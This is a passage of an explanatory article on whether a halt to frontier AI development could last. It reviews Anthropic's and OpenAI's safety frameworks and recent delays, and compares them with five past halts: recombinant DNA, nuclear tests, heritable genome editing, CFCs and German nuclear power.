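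Williams and Freund initially disliked the change, because a pause would have been a credible warning to the world. They came to think it was better than keeping a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to honour. They also like the new Risk Reports, in which the company explains why it goes ahead with a model despite the dangers. But the old promise at least made it harder for Anthropic to go ahead, because breaking a promise is more likely to cause an outcry than admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report.

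Anthropic announced its six-week delay nine months after dropping the promise, so the promise was a poor guide to what the company would do. OpenAI's framework had a clearer effect, since the evidence about Astra's hacking abilities triggered restrictions under rules the company had already published. Such rules can be useful even if a company would abandon them in an extreme case, because staff know in advance who has to stop what.

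Amodei thinks competition can spread good safety practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Within months of Anthropic's first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. But Williams and Freund worry that companies could just as easily copy a retreat, using Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

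### Five halts in other fields

The AI companies' stops lasted weeks, so they can't show whether a halt could last for years. The table describes five halts in other fields.

| What stopped | Commercial value at the time | Who had to stop | Ease of checking | Substitutes | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Almost none yet | A small number of laboratories, mostly with public funding | Hard, but researchers knew one another's work | Less risky experiments | 7 months | Safety rules replaced it |
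| Nuclear weapons tests, 1958–61 | None, but great military value | 3 governments | Easy above ground, hard below it | Existing weapons and laboratory work | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Heritable human genome editing, since about 2015 | Small and unproven | Any laboratory with the skills and embryos | Hard | Embryo screening, for most couples | Over 10 years | Still in place, with one known breach |
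| CFCs, from 1987 | Substantial, around $600 million a year for the largest producer | A few dozen producers, and eventually nearly every government | Fairly easy | New chemicals, often from the same companies | Decades | Still in place |
| German nuclear power, 2011–23 | High, with 22% of the country's electricity in 2010 | 4 main companies in 1 country | Very easy | Coal, gas, renewables and imports | 12 years to close the last reactors | Still in place |

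In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. One such experiment was putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The group feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The halt ended because scientists had a plan for working safely. Anthropic says it wants its own delay to end in much the same way.

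The nuclear test moratorium ended when the Soviet Union abandoned it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They could not agree on inspections, which mattered because instruments at the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It then exploded dozens of bombs in little more than two months, including the most powerful ever tested, and had evidently prepared during the talks. Opponents of an AI pause fear a similar buildup, which they call an overhang, followed by rapid progress when the pause ends.

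In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They kept to it, and each could easily detect the others' explosions in the atmosphere. But the United States and the Soviet Union moved their programmes underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it moved its chips from Astra to other models.

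### The halts that lasted

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited the procedure and none explicitly permitted it.

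This halt has survived even though a skilled team could break it in an ordinary laboratory. Few people lose much by obeying it. Most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can have their embryos screened instead, and a country that allowed editing would gain no quick advantage over others. If editing became safe and could make children healthier or more intelligent, the incentive to break the halt would be much stronger.

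Manufacturers used chemicals called CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and foam until scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production, and they later agreed to end it almost completely. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years. It sold around $600 million of CFCs a year, but that was only about 2% of its revenue, and it could make the replacements. Once regulation looked likely, DuPont had a reason to develop new chemicals and to want its competitors to stop making the old ones.

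The Montreal Protocol made staying outside it expensive by restricting trade with countries that had not joined. It also paid poorer countries to switch. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later attributed much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after this became public. Scientists could detect the cheating from another continent because the chemical remained in the air, but an AI training run leaves no such trace.

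Germany closed a much more valuable industry, nuclear power. In 2010 the government allowed power companies to run their reactors for an average of 12 more years. Months later, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, it reversed that decision, shut eight reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for the others. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis, the government kept the last three open for only three and a half months past the deadline, until April 2023.

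The companies went to court, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. The cost to society was probably far higher. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures cost about $12 billion a year, mostly because pollution from the fossil-fuel plants that replaced the reactors killed about 1,100 more people a year. A halt can therefore last even if it is expensive and does more harm than good.

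### Which conditions mattered?

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the clearest case of a lasting halt to something highly profitable. The government could enforce the phase-out because nobody can hide a nuclear power station. Voters strongly opposed nuclear power after Fukushima, and everyone could still buy electricity. No rival could use its own reactors to gain lasting power over Germany. France kept its nuclear industry, but at worst this left German businesses with higher energy bills than their French competitors.

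Substitutes were important in all three halts that have lasted. CFC producers sold replacement chemicals, German households got their power from other sources, and couples could use embryo screening. The number of participants seems to have mattered less. Three governments could not sustain the test moratorium, while nearly every government has joined the CFC agreement.

Halts on CFCs, nuclear reactors and atmospheric nuclear tests held partly because compliance was easy to check, but easy checking was not always necessary. The halt on genome editing depends more on the threat of professional disgrace, criminal law and the small reward for cheating. A halt on AI could not rely on these, because a secret training run could be worth billions of dollars to a company and far more to a government.

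Five cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since several usually occur together. They do rule out the simplest version of the incentive argument, that no society will give up something profitable. They are weaker evidence that rival powers will give up something they believe would decide which of them is stronger.

### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

Recombinant DNA research is the closest precedent for how the calls to halt AI development began. Researchers at the frontier of their field warned about their own work, as AI company employees did in July 2026. But Berg's colleagues had no billion-dollar products to protect, and most depended on public funding that an agency could withdraw. AI companies already have customers and shareholders, and they do much of the leading work in secret.

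The CFC agreement is a better precedent for controlling supplies, since governments could restrict the trade in AI chips with countries that refused to join. But DuPont's new chemicals did the same job as CFCs, while AI companies' existing models would only partly substitute for new ones. A cheaper version of last year's model would be of little use to a company that wants an AI able to do the work of a top scientist.

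A halt between the United States and China would look most like the nuclear test moratorium. Each government would worry that the other was preparing to break the halt and that small violations would be impossible to detect. Both also believe that their security depends on the outcome of their competition in AI. But both might come to fear losing control of a large training run, whereas the Soviet Union did not expect a nuclear test to destroy the country.

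Germany shows that one government can halt companies' work within its borders, and the Fable 5 order shows that the United States can act even faster. Neither government had to persuade a hostile power to do the same. A German-style halt on AI would be easiest if voters feared AI more than falling behind, and a serious accident could change which they fear more.

### The profits nobody saw

Any list of past halts underestimates how much money people have given up, because nobody learns what a technology stopped early would have earned. Recombinant DNA seemed to have almost no commercial value in 1974. Stanford University and the University of California applied for a patent on the method that November, during the moratorium, and eventually earned about $255 million from licences. Companies used the technology to make human insulin and many other medicines. If the moratorium had become permanent,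 people would now think it had given up very little money.

The market for heritable genome editing may be small today partly because the law has prevented anyone from building one. Because a halt can cause low profits, the connection between low profits and lasting halts is weaker evidence than it first appears that low profits make halts last.

The same problem affects the AI cases in the opposite direction. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their delays, but a company that shelved a dangerous model might tell nobody. A company that considered a pause and rejected it would have even less reason to say so.

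AI's value is already clearer than the value of the earlier technologies was when people agreed to stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, about 175 times DuPont's yearly sales of CFCs, before adjusting for inflation. Investors have also paid for growth that a halt would prevent. Berg and his colleagues acted before their field had such investors, but it is too late to do that with frontier AI.
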